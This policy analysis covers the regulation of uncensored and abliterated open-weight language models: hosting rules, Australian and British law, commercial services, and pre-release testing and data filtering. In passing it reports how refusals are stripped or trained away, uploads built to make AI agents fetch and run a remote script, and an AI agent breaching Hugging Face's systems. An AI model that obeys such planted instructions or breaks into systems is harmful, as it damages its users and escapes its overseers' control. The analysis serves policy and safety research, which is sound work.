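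In November 2026 a security firm found five uploads on Hugging Face that contained attacks on the people who downloaded them. At least four were advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the others were designed to make AI agents fetch and run a script from the internet. Hugging Face disabled all five. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that an identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads.

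The reporter could tell that the files were identical because they had the same digital fingerprint, a number calculated from a file's contents. Hosting sites could share a list of these fingerprints and automatically block exact copies. This would work well against known malware, but an uploader could get an uncensored model past the block by compressing it slightly differently, which changes the fingerprint.

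### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face does not ban uncensored models as such. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the site's rules, quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. The policy also forbids sexual material involving minors. Whether these rules cover an uncensored model therefore depends largely on whether removing its refusals counts as designing it for harm.

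Hugging Face's enforcement has not made the answer clear. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong hacking skills, that its uploader had described as abliterated for offensive cyber operations. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, and the uploader advertised that it refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Models from other uploaders also remained, including one described as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and not the others.

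A rule that depends on how a model is marketed is easy to apply, but an uploader can get around it by changing the description and leaving the weights alone. GitHub has a similar rule against projects that promote the use of AI to create terrorist propaganda, sexual material involving minors or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub also considers how the author configured the project, which is harder to disguise than the marketing.

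Even a rule about labels would somewhat reduce casual access. Novices find uncensored models by searching for the word "uncensored", and moderators can find them the same way. If uploaders dropped the word to avoid moderators, many novices would no longer find the models either.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the site is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He said that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone was different. Weidmann replied that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

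After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then turned to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The incident helps to explain why the company might hesitate to ban models for being too willing to discuss malware. It doesn't prove that anyone needs abliterated models, because GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model with weak safeguards.

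The decision may soon belong to Nvidia, a much bigger company that agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and mentions safety among the things Nvidia could improve. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and organised the industry's letter against limits on open-weight models, so it is unlikely to volunteer for strict controls. But as a large American company with assets all over the world, it would find a fine harder to ignore than an anonymous uploader would.

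### Could a site find the models?

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to Huang. The 12,360 uploads that 10a Labs identified are about 0.4 percent of that total. A site would first have to find these uploads, but it could then remove all of them without disturbing most of its users.

Hosting sites already inspect uploads for other dangers. Hugging Face works with the security company Protect AI to scan models for malicious code, and users can see the result before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from the Australian regulator eSafety. This kind of scan looks for hidden programs. It can't show whether a model will refuse a request, because testing that requires running the model and asking.

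Lin and colleagues considered such testing impractical on a large scale because each model takes at least ten minutes to install. At that rate, one machine would take 57 years to install 3 million models, but a hundred machines would take about seven months, which is manageable for a company worth almost $13 billion. Many of the 3 million aren't language models, and the site could start with popular models and those derived from a known uncensored model.

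The testing would catch models that had lost their refusals, but people would then argue about how many refusals are enough. It would also flag base models such as Mistral's and some ordinary models with weak safeguards. A site could avoid that argument by leaving the models up and adding a check before download. Hugging Face already lets uploaders require people to accept conditions before downloading a model. It hasn't said it will require this for every model that fails a test, but it could, perhaps with proof of age.

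Hugging Face has a milder tool, a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes as a way to spare people violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. The tag helps people who want to avoid such material, but it would probably also help a fifteen-year-old find an uncensored model.

### What Australia requires

Australia has two sets of rules for "model distribution platforms", services that offer AI models and let users upload them. The stricter set is eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). It took effect on 22 December 2024, though eSafety promised in its *Phase 1 Standards (Class 1A and 1B Material) Regulatory Guidance* (2024) to hold off on most enforcement for six months. The standard applies to foreign sites to the extent that Australians use them.

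For hosting sites, the standard's main duties concern sexual material involving children and "pro-terror material". The latter includes direct or indirect instruction on carrying out a terrorist act, so a bomb recipe for an attack could qualify. Instructions for an ordinary robbery or a browser exploit would not. A site has to do the following:

- write terms that require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use a model to generate either kind of material
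- enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and be ready to produce evidence that it did
- take appropriate action, such as limiting access, when it learns that somebody has used one of its models in this way
- run systems that deter and disrupt such use of the site
- give Australians a way to report material, including material that one of its models generated

In November 2025, Hugging Face changed its terms after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns. eSafety said Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children. The new terms require every account holder to reduce this risk before uploading a model. eSafety compared hosting sites to app stores and called them "gatekeepers" of powerful models. If Hugging Face fails to act on a breach of its terms, eSafety can seek the same penalties as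 it can against a chatbot company that skips age checks.

Those terms are awkward to apply to abliterated language models. A model's refusals are its main protection against writing instructions for a terrorist attack, so it is hard to see how someone who removes them has taken steps to minimise that risk. On a strict reading, Hugging Face might have to act against thousands of models as soon as somebody pointed them out. But the standard requires only "appropriate" action, which depends on how serious the risk is. eSafety's public complaints about the site have concerned sexual images, and the thousands of abliterated models are still on it.

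Except for the purpose of reports and complaints, the standard, like the code that covers chatbots, excludes material that someone generates with a downloaded model and doesn't store on the site. The duty to act on a misused model still appears to apply, because it concerns the model and not the output. If police told Hugging Face that a man in Perth had used a downloaded model to write instructions for an attack, the site might have to stop offering the model, but the man's copy would still work.

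The second set of rules is in eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), which also requires age checks for high-risk chatbots. Clause 11 requires much less of hosting sites. They must tell customers to obey Australian content law, take proportionate action against those who don't, provide a way to contact them, answer the regulator promptly and report on their compliance if asked. A site may decide its existing terms are sufficient. It doesn't have to assess its risks, test any model or check anyone's age.

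Some hosting sites also let visitors try a model on the site itself, without downloading it. Under a note in the code, a site with this feature does not count as a high-impact AI service, even if its models can produce violent instructions or pornography. So an Australian fifteen-year-old would normally face an age check on an uncensored chatbot's own website, but the code requires none if he uses the same model on a hosting site's demonstration page. The regulator could close this gap more easily than most, because the site runs the model and could check users' ages as a chatbot company does.

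### European, British and American duties

The European Union has no comparable rule specifically for sites that host AI models. Its Digital Services Act requires every host to offer a way to report illegal content, and a host that knowingly leaves such content up can become liable for it. The Act bars governments from making hosts monitor everything users upload. An uncensored language model is not illegal content in itself, so a report about a typical one would not oblige the site to act. The heaviest duties, such as yearly assessments of risks to society, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, according to Huang.

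Britain's Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, which probably includes Hugging Face. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and remove it when they become aware of it. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue. The duty to remove a model would again apply only if the file itself were illegal. If a British court held that section 58 of the Terrorism Act covered an abliterated model, hosting sites would have a strong reason to withdraw such models from Britain without waiting for anyone to prosecute a user.

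Regulators in the EU and Britain have paid more attention to image tools. The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven produced fake nude pictures without any attempt to get around safeguards. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that EU and British authorities are looking into the matter. Britain has also passed a law against distributing tools for making such pictures, though it was not yet in force in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Parliament could define those tools by their single function, which a general-purpose language model doesn't have.

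In the United States, federal law protects websites from most civil claims over what their users upload. That protection doesn't cover federal crimes, but the crime of distributing bomb-making information requires knowledge or intent that a hosting site would rarely have.

### Companies that sell uncensored models

Venice.ai is the most developed commercial service that 10a Labs examined. It offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and several it sells as uncensored. It commissioned one of these uncensored models from the creator of Dolphin and reports that the model refuses 2.2 percent of requests. Another is a Chinese model altered with Weidmann's software. Prices start at $0.20 per million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends, so price deters very few people.

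A government can regulate a company that hosts a model more easily than it can regulate a file, because every request passes through the company's computers. The company can also block all users in a country. A British company that ran three of the most popular services for making fake nudes withdrew them from Australia after a formal warning from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. When a company withdraws a hosted model, users have no working copy unless the company has also published the weights.

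Payments are another point of control. Lin and colleagues cite Muah.AI, a service with a reported 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month. Few card companies would want that business if regulators objected. Civitai changed its rules because of payment processors. Services that take cryptocurrency are less exposed, but they lose customers who don't have any.

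Some people use a hosted model through an app that its owner doesn't run. Programmers can connect their own apps to Venice's models, and 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that used Venice's service or the model it commissioned. At least one was a clone of WormGPT, a well-known criminal chatbot. When a teenager uses somebody else's app, Venice may know only the programmer's account. A requirement to check age or identity would then have to apply to the app's operator as well, or Venice would have to make its business customers check their users.

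A model offered as a service can also circulate as files. After Venice commissioned its own uncensored model, other people uploaded 73 versions of it to Hugging Face. If a regulator ordered Venice to stop offering the model, those copies would stay on Hugging Face. Any rule for such companies should therefore cover publishing the weights as well as running the service.

The companies defend themselves partly on grounds of privacy. Venice presents itself as a private alternative to chatbots that store users' conversations, which is a fair selling point for someone with questions about drugs or sex. But a company can protect privacy without answering every request. It could screen each one automatically and delete it straight afterwards, although people who distrust the company would have to take its word that it had deleted anything.

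A spokesperson for Abliteration, the Californian start-up, defends the company by saying its models won't describe child sexual abuse or self-harm. This is a commercial promise that the company could drop at any time. But if a company can block those subjects in a model it sells as free of refusals, it can probably block step-by-step help with a mass killing too. A law could make that a minimum for every hosted service and leave the rest, including crime novels and frank medical answers, to the companies and their customers.

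## What can the law do about copies already on people's computers?

Duties on websites and hosted services do not affect copies people have already downloaded, and nobody can delete those copies remotely. A government's two main options are to punish people for possessing a model and to make further copies harder to find. Britain has passed a law against possessing one narrow kind of AI tool, and efforts against film piracy give some idea of how many people give up when a free file becomes harder to reach.

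### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's file size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the size of each weight. Developers usually publish weights at two bytes each, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. A compressed copy is 4 or 5 gigabytes, about the size of a high-definition film. It downloads in around seven minutes on a 100-megabit connection, and a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can usually run it. A compressed model with 70 billion weights needs about 40 gigabytes. Running it at a useful speed requires an expensive computer, but almost anyone can store it and pass it on.

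If each of the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs counted took up 5 gigabytes, they would total about 17 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

People can also share models without a hosting site. In a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, users download pieces of a file from one another and pass them on to others. A short line of text is enough to identify the file, and there is no central server to shut down. But a file stays available only while the volunteers online have all its pieces between them, so obscure files often disappear, while popular ones last for years.

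Model weights don't check a licence over the internet, so a company can't disable them remotely as it can some software. A downloaded copy will work offline in ten years as well as it does today. Records of who has a copy are also incomplete. Hugging Face lets people download most models without an account, so it may have a record of only an internet address and a time. If someone copies a model onto a memory stick, no company has a record of it.

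### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The full set was about 220 gigabytes. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that carried the files or helped people get them, but the files kept circulating. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run the smallest model on a MacBook. That May, Eric Hartford published his first uncensored models, some of which were adapted from LLaMA.

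Meta failed to recall the leaked copies of its LLaMA model in 2023, despite advantages that a government trying to recall today's models would lack. It knew whom it had approved to receive the weights, and it began to act within weeks, when there were few copies. But the leak is only a partial test of the law, because Meta relied on takedown requests and doesn't seem to have sued anyone for sharing the files. It also had little reason to pursue the old copies after July, when it released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

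Weidmann is already preparing for removals by working to keep his software available. Keeping the software available matters more than preserving any one model, because people who have it would soon make new altered copies even if a government deleted every one on the internet.

### Britain's possession offence

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (clause 65 of the bill in March) makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess an AI tool for making sexual images of children. Other sections create matching offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

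The offence covers making or adapting a "thing" for creating such images or for "facilitating" their creation. It also covers possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing that somebody has made or adapted for that use. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so a file of weights qualifies. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the owner ever made an image or meant to.

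An owner has a defence if he can prove one of the following:

- he received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time
- he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect
- he had it in order to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings
- he had it for the work of an intelligence agency, or for Ofcom's work on online safety

There is no general defence of reasonable excuse like the one in section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, so independent researchers and journalists would be at risk. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says ministers will be able to authorise suitable organisations to possess these tools for testing. An internet company that stores one for a user commits no offence if it didn't know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. This means a hosting site doesn't have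 to search its uploads but does have to act on reports.

The police cannot use the offence yet. Some parts of the Act took effect in June, but ministers choose when section 72 starts, and they had not brought it into force by late August 2026.

An uncensored language model would almost never count as one of these tools. It produces text, while the offence concerns images, and the person who removed its refusals removed them for every subject. A prosecutor might argue that the model "facilitates" the creation of images if it writes instructions for an image generator, but would still have to show that somebody made or adapted the model for that use.

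This law was easier to write than a ban on uncensored models would be, because making or having the images was already a crime. A tool built to produce them has no lawful use outside investigation and testing. Offenders adapt general image models by training them on abuse pictures or on the likeness of a particular child, and this can leave evidence. The factsheet mentions one anonymous web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. By contrast, most of what an uncensored language model writes is lawful, and having a copy on a laptop doesn't show whether the owner intends to write a crime novel or build a bomb.

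The factsheet also says the offence won't criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. A developer whose general image model can produce such pictures seems safe from prosecution. It is less clear whether the offence covers someone who removes an image model's filters so that it will make any sexual picture. He could say he adapted it for adult pornography, and the court would have to decide what the model was for. Under a similar law for language models, prosecutors would face that problem in nearly every case against the owner of an abliterated model.

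Parliament did not extend the ban on possession to every harmful image tool. The Home Office's police guidance on "nudification" tools, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), covers the offences of making and supplying them. A person who only has such a tool commits none of these offences, even though the tool's only function is to produce fake nudes.

### Hall's arguments about a wider offence

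In his report covering 2023, Jonathan Hall considered whether Britain needs an offence for AI tools that produce terrorist content, mainly because of the distance between the person who prepares a model and the person who misuses it. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to encourage or assist someone else's crime, but a prosecutor usually needs a link between the two people. That link is hard to find if one person trains a model, a second hosts it and a third asks it for propaganda.

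A tools offence would remove the need for a link. It would be modelled on the Computer Misuse Act 1990 offence of making or supplying hacking tools, which can apply before anyone else has received the program. Hall adds that Parliament reacted to terrorists' use of the internet many years late and could repeat the mistake with AI. He also points out that the Online Safety Act defines terrorist content by reference to terrorism offences, so any gap in those offences also limits what websites have to remove. Even a law that led to few prosecutions would make clear to technology companies that terrorist chatbots should not be available to the public.

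Hall also presents the plausible opposing view that AI is just another technology that terrorists will exploit, as they have exploited vans. Many of the people involved live abroad, where British police can't reach them, and the fear of a terrorism charge could drive honest developers out of Britain. Audits, licences and civil liability might do more good.

He also doubts that people should answer for distant consequences of what they publish. Darren Osborne, who murdered a worshipper near a mosque in Finsbury Park in 2017, had been obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, and nobody thought the BBC was liable.

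The comparison with the BBC documentary is a stronger defence of someone who publishes a general model than of someone who builds a chatbot to recruit terrorists, because the documentary, unlike such a chatbot, had an honest purpose. Hall accepts this distinction, so any offence he would support depends on what the tool is for.

### Proving what a model was for

A language model's purpose is very hard to prove because what it writes depends so heavily on the question. Hall observes that a chatbot playing Osama bin Laden will still give its user a recipe for lemon sponge. A prosecutor can't establish the model's purpose by showing one terrible answer, and the defence can produce any number of innocent ones.

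The legal definition of terrorist propaganda also makes prosecution harder. It covers material that encourages acts of terrorism or invites support for a banned organisation, but often excludes other material that terrorist groups circulate, such as pictures of atrocities. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody designed the model to produce text that meets this definition, not just hateful or gruesome text.

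Hall therefore prefers an offence for programs specifically designed to stir up hatred on grounds such as race or religion. It would cover most terrorist propaganda under a broader and more familiar test, without labelling every offender a terrorist. He rejects an offence of making, possessing or even accessing a model with the intention that it generate terrorist statements, partly because this would apply to a person experimenting with a chatbot for satire.

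Hall thinks that removing a model's guardrails is generally too remote from terrorism to be a terrorist offence, unless someone does it specifically to get terrorist content. Neither version of his proposal would therefore cover a typical abliterated model. Evidence that a model was covered would mostly be in the training data, the advertising or the developer's messages, rather than in the weights. A person who had only downloaded the file might have none of that evidence on his computer and might not know about it.

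The government has neither adopted nor rejected Hall's recommendation. As Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025) accepted in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that terrorism law is difficult to apply to developers and others who work on a model before it reaches a user. She agreed to include the recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation, but gave no date and did not promise a bill.

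| British offence | What it covers | Status | A typical abliterated language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for sexual images of children | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Passed, but not in force in late August 2026 | Not covered |
| Nudification tools | Making, adapting, supplying | Passed; police guidance published in October 2026 | Not covered |
| Hacking tools | Making, adapting or supplying; obtaining one to use or pass on for hacking | In force | Covered only with the necessary intent or belief about hacking |
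| Hall's proposed hatred offence | Making, adapting and supplying, and perhaps obtaining | No bill | Not covered |

### How police would find a model

If Parliament went further than Hall and banned the possession of uncensored language models, the police could look for owners in two ways. They could ask a hosting site for its download records, though the site may be abroad and an internet address often identifies a household rather than a person. They could also join a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, where users can see one another's addresses unless they hide them with a VPN, and record the addresses of people who share a banned file, as investigators already do with abuse images.

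The police would probably find most models on computers they had seized for another reason. Finding a model would be easy, because few other files on a household computer are as large and model files come in a handful of recognisable formats. Deciding whether it was illegal would take longer. An examiner could first check whether the file exactly matched a known uncensored model. If it didn't, somebody would have to run the model, ask it a standard set of questions and defend the results in court. If the disk was encrypted, the police might be unable to find or test the model at all.

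Hall also warns that phones and computers now store so much that the government should think about how long police may detain travellers while examining their devices. Mahmood accepted that recommendation. A requirement to test every language model on a device would make these examinations longer.

Police can check for known abuse images much faster. British officers keep a database of millions of files from past investigations, and software can compare a phone with it in about 15 seconds. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets border officers order a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains such images. Refusing without good cause is an offence, and officers can then seize the device and copy everything on it. In trials where travellers could refuse, more than 80 percent agreed to a scan. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70 percent of the devices produced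 useful intelligence. The factsheet doesn't explain how officers chose those travellers, so this rate can't be used to predict what scans of the general public would find.

A similar scan could find exact copies of popular uncensored models, but it would miss a copy that someone had compressed differently, just as the border scan misses any image that isn't in the database. Software could instead compare the weights and report near matches. However, an abliterated model differs only slightly from the original, so a loose comparison could easily lead to false accusations against people who have the original.

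### Scanning everyone's devices

A border check affects a few suspects. A government that wanted to find models in people's homes would need every phone and computer to run software that searches for banned files and reports them.

Apple came close to building something like this for abuse images. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos with a list of known images before uploading them to iCloud. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups objected, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper, Hal Abelson and 13 other computer scientists argued that such a system would be open to abuse by governments, criminals and even people close to the user. They worried most that once the scanner was on every device, a government could search for something else just by changing the list.

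A scan that matches files loosely enough to recognise altered copies would also flag innocent people. If it checked 50 million devices and wrongly reported one in 10,000, it would report 5,000 people who had done nothing illegal.

People who run models at home would also be among those best able to avoid the scan. Many use Linux, a free operating system that anyone can modify, and could remove the scanner or never install it. The scan would cover every family's photographs and letters and still miss a large share of the people it was meant to find. The argument for accepting these drawbacks is strongest for images that harm a real child each time they are copied, and much weaker for a language model that most owners use lawfully.

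### Deterrence or an extra charge?

A possession offence deters people mainly if they expect the police to catch them. Daniel Nagin, a criminologist who reviewed the research in 2013, concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence. People who keep a banned model on their own computers would be unlikely to get caught. If 100,000 people in Britain had one and the police found 100 of them a year, each owner's risk of being caught that year would be one in a thousand.

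The law would still influence people with something to lose. Companies and universities would delete their copies, British websites would stop offering the files, and some hobbyists would decide that a chatbot wasn't worth a criminal record. Few of these people are the dangerous ones. Somebody planning a murder already risks a life sentence, and a fifteen-year-old may not know the offence exists. Teenagers have continued to download bomb manuals despite section 58.

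The offence would probably be most useful after an arrest. If police found a worrying teenager with an uncensored model but no provable plan, they could charge him with possession and gain time to investigate. This would help if their suspicion was right, but the charge would also be tempting when they were wrong, because it is easy to prove. Having the model would be very little evidence either way. Saved instructions for an attack are much better evidence of danger, and British law already covers those.

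A young suspect could be given a youth diversion order instead of being prosecuted. Mahmood describes this order, which the government put in the same bill as the offence for image generators. It applies to people aged 21 and under in terrorism-related cases, and is meant to protect the public while steering the young person away from further offending. An order restricting a teenager's devices might do more good than convicting him of possessing a file he could download again.

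### What happened when governments blocked piracy sites

Supporters of restrictions often concede that determined people will get hold of a model, but argue that small obstacles would still stop many others. Film piracy is a test of this argument, because pirated films, like models, are free files that people can copy without limit.

British courts have ordered internet providers to block piracy sites in several waves. Brett Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang studied three of these waves in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each block.

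In 2012, providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site. Its users moved to other piracy sites or used VPNs, and their use of legal services didn't rise. In 2014, providers blocked 53 sites at once. Affected users pirated less, and their use of paid legal services rose by 7 to 12 percent. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers estimated that visits to the 53 sites fell by 90 percent and total piracy among affected users by 22 percent. The researchers' centre at Carnegie Mellon University received money from the film industry, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

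Other studies found weaker effects. Joost Poort and colleagues found no lasting change in the share of the population that downloaded from illegal sources after a Dutch block on The Pirate Bay. In Germany, police closed kino.to, the most popular illegal streaming site, in June 2011. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert found that its users' piracy fell by about 30 percent over the next four weeks, while their use of licensed services rose by only 2.5 percent. New sites then appeared and piracy soon recovered.

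These results are fairly consistent. Action against one site mostly moves people elsewhere, while action against dozens at once moderately reduces use, at least for a while. This suggests that removing an account from Hugging Face, or even every uncensored model on the site, would achieve little unless other sites did the same.

### Which users would friction stop?

If downloads of uncensored models fell by 22 percent, the figure for piracy, nearly four-fifths of them would remain, but the fall for models could be larger or smaller.

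Blocking websites would work less well against uncensored models than it does against film piracy, because people who pirate films meet the block each time they want a new one, while someone who wants a model needs to get past it only once. Blocks would therefore affect new users and people who want a better model much more than people who already have a copy. Piracy sites are also easier to block without harming anyone else. Because web traffic is encrypted, an internet provider can usually block a whole site but not a single page, and blocking Hugging Face would cut off some 3 million models to block a few thousand uncensored ones.

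Other differences make friction more effective against local models than against film piracy. Watching a pirated film takes little more than a click, while a novice who wants a local model has to choose a file, find a program and check that the computer can run it, and may give up at any of these steps. Most people also have a good substitute, since an ordinary chatbot will answer nearly everything they ask.

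If uncensored models were harder to find, the people who gave up looking would mostly be curious users, teenagers following a video and people who wanted an answer that evening. A hacker, a fraudster or a patient terrorist would keep searching, so making the models harder to find is mainly useful against impulsive acts.

There is good evidence from outside computing that minor obstacles can prevent impulsive harm. In 1998 Britain limited the number of paracetamol tablets in a packet, although people could still buy more by visiting several shops. Keith Hawton and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2013 that deaths from paracetamol overdoses in England and Wales over the following 11 years were 43 percent lower than expected from earlier trends. Other changes may explain part of the fall. A packet of tablets runs out, but a downloaded model stays on the computer, so someone who downloaded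 it before a crisis can use it during one without having to obtain it again.

Hosting sites, app stores and the makers of programs such as Ollama could create this kind of friction by no longer recommending uncensored models and by adding a check before the download. This wouldn't require a possession offence or searches of people's homes. If most of the benefit comes from people giving up early, prison sentences for those who already have a copy would add little.

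## What could be required of developers before they release a model?

Before releasing a model, a developer holds every copy and can still change the model or keep it private. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. That August it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were later downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same faults in that model, OpenAI could only have published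 a better one and hoped that people switched.

A law could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, leave dangerous knowledge out of its training data, or build safeguards that still work after someone modifies the model.

### Testing a model with its safeguards removed

Developers usually test a model as they plan to release it, with its refusals intact. This is a poor measure of an open-weight model's risk, because other people will remove the refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore made the most dangerous version it could and tested that, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes.

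OpenAI's team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team first retrained gpt-oss to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's other abilities. It then trained the model further in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

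One test asked for written answers about planning biological attacks. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the altered version outscored human experts. A regulator who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do once altered. However, even the altered version did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

One standard OpenAI used to judge the results was its own "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, in hacking and on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High in either field.

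OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had not given the other models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

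Comparing each model only with its predecessors allows small increases in danger to add up. If every release were 5 percent more dangerous than the best model already available, each would look acceptable, but after ten releases the danger would have risen by 63 percent. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level avoids this problem, provided that the company doesn't move it.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Z.ai has since endorsed the idea in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation (Tse and colleagues). The framework recommends judging a model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. Under the framework, a developer should publish the weights in full only if the risk stays acceptable even for "uncensored or maliciously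 fine-tuned variants". If the risk is higher but tolerable, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should hold the release.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for examination, then to customers as a hosted model, and finally as public weights. Even so, after the weights were public, Anthropic's researchers found that an altered copy complied in every one of their simulated attacks. If Z.ai had published a similar result before releasing the weights, outsiders could have argued about whether it should release them.

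Testing a model doesn't make it safer, so the value of a testing requirement depends on what happens after a bad result. A test also gives only a minimum estimate of the danger, because attackers may find better methods later. Few small developers could afford a test on OpenAI's scale. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed models and ask for much less from models well behind them.

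### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals gives users access only to what it has learned. If it was never trained on text about dangerous viruses, an abliterated copy should answer questions about them, but poorly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on text that included the relevant biology and some on text that left it out.

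They filtered the text in two stages:

1. A program looked in every document for terms typical of 24,453 papers on worrying areas of biology. It passed any document with fewer than two of these terms, which cleared more than 90 percent of them.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to discard.

The second stage is meant to keep harmless documents that the word search flagged, such as a biology lesson that mentions pathogens. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped this stage and discarded all the flagged text, about 8 percent of the main training text. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training.

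The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions on harmless subjects related to biological weapons. Such tests are easy to game, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

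The team then tested the filtered models as an attacker would, by retraining them on the missing subjects. The models resisted 10,000 retraining steps (small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. That was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

That is still not much text. The models originally learned from 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many. The attack ran for 17 hours on two specialised processors, which someone could rent for roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good text would be harder, and they note that a similar set of papers and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much that would delay a real attacker, who could also use published papers.

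The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But these models were weak for their size, and standard tests might miss damage to subjects close to the filtered material. Virologists would also lose a useful tool, since the papers filtered out are also used in vaccine research.

Filtering fails if the user supplies the missing text. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of the dangerous subject prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. Someone who already has the right paper gains less from a model, although a novice may still need help to understand it. Filtering is therefore most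 effective when the dangerous knowledge is hard to find.

A weak filter on training data may achieve nothing. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than they would have expected without it.

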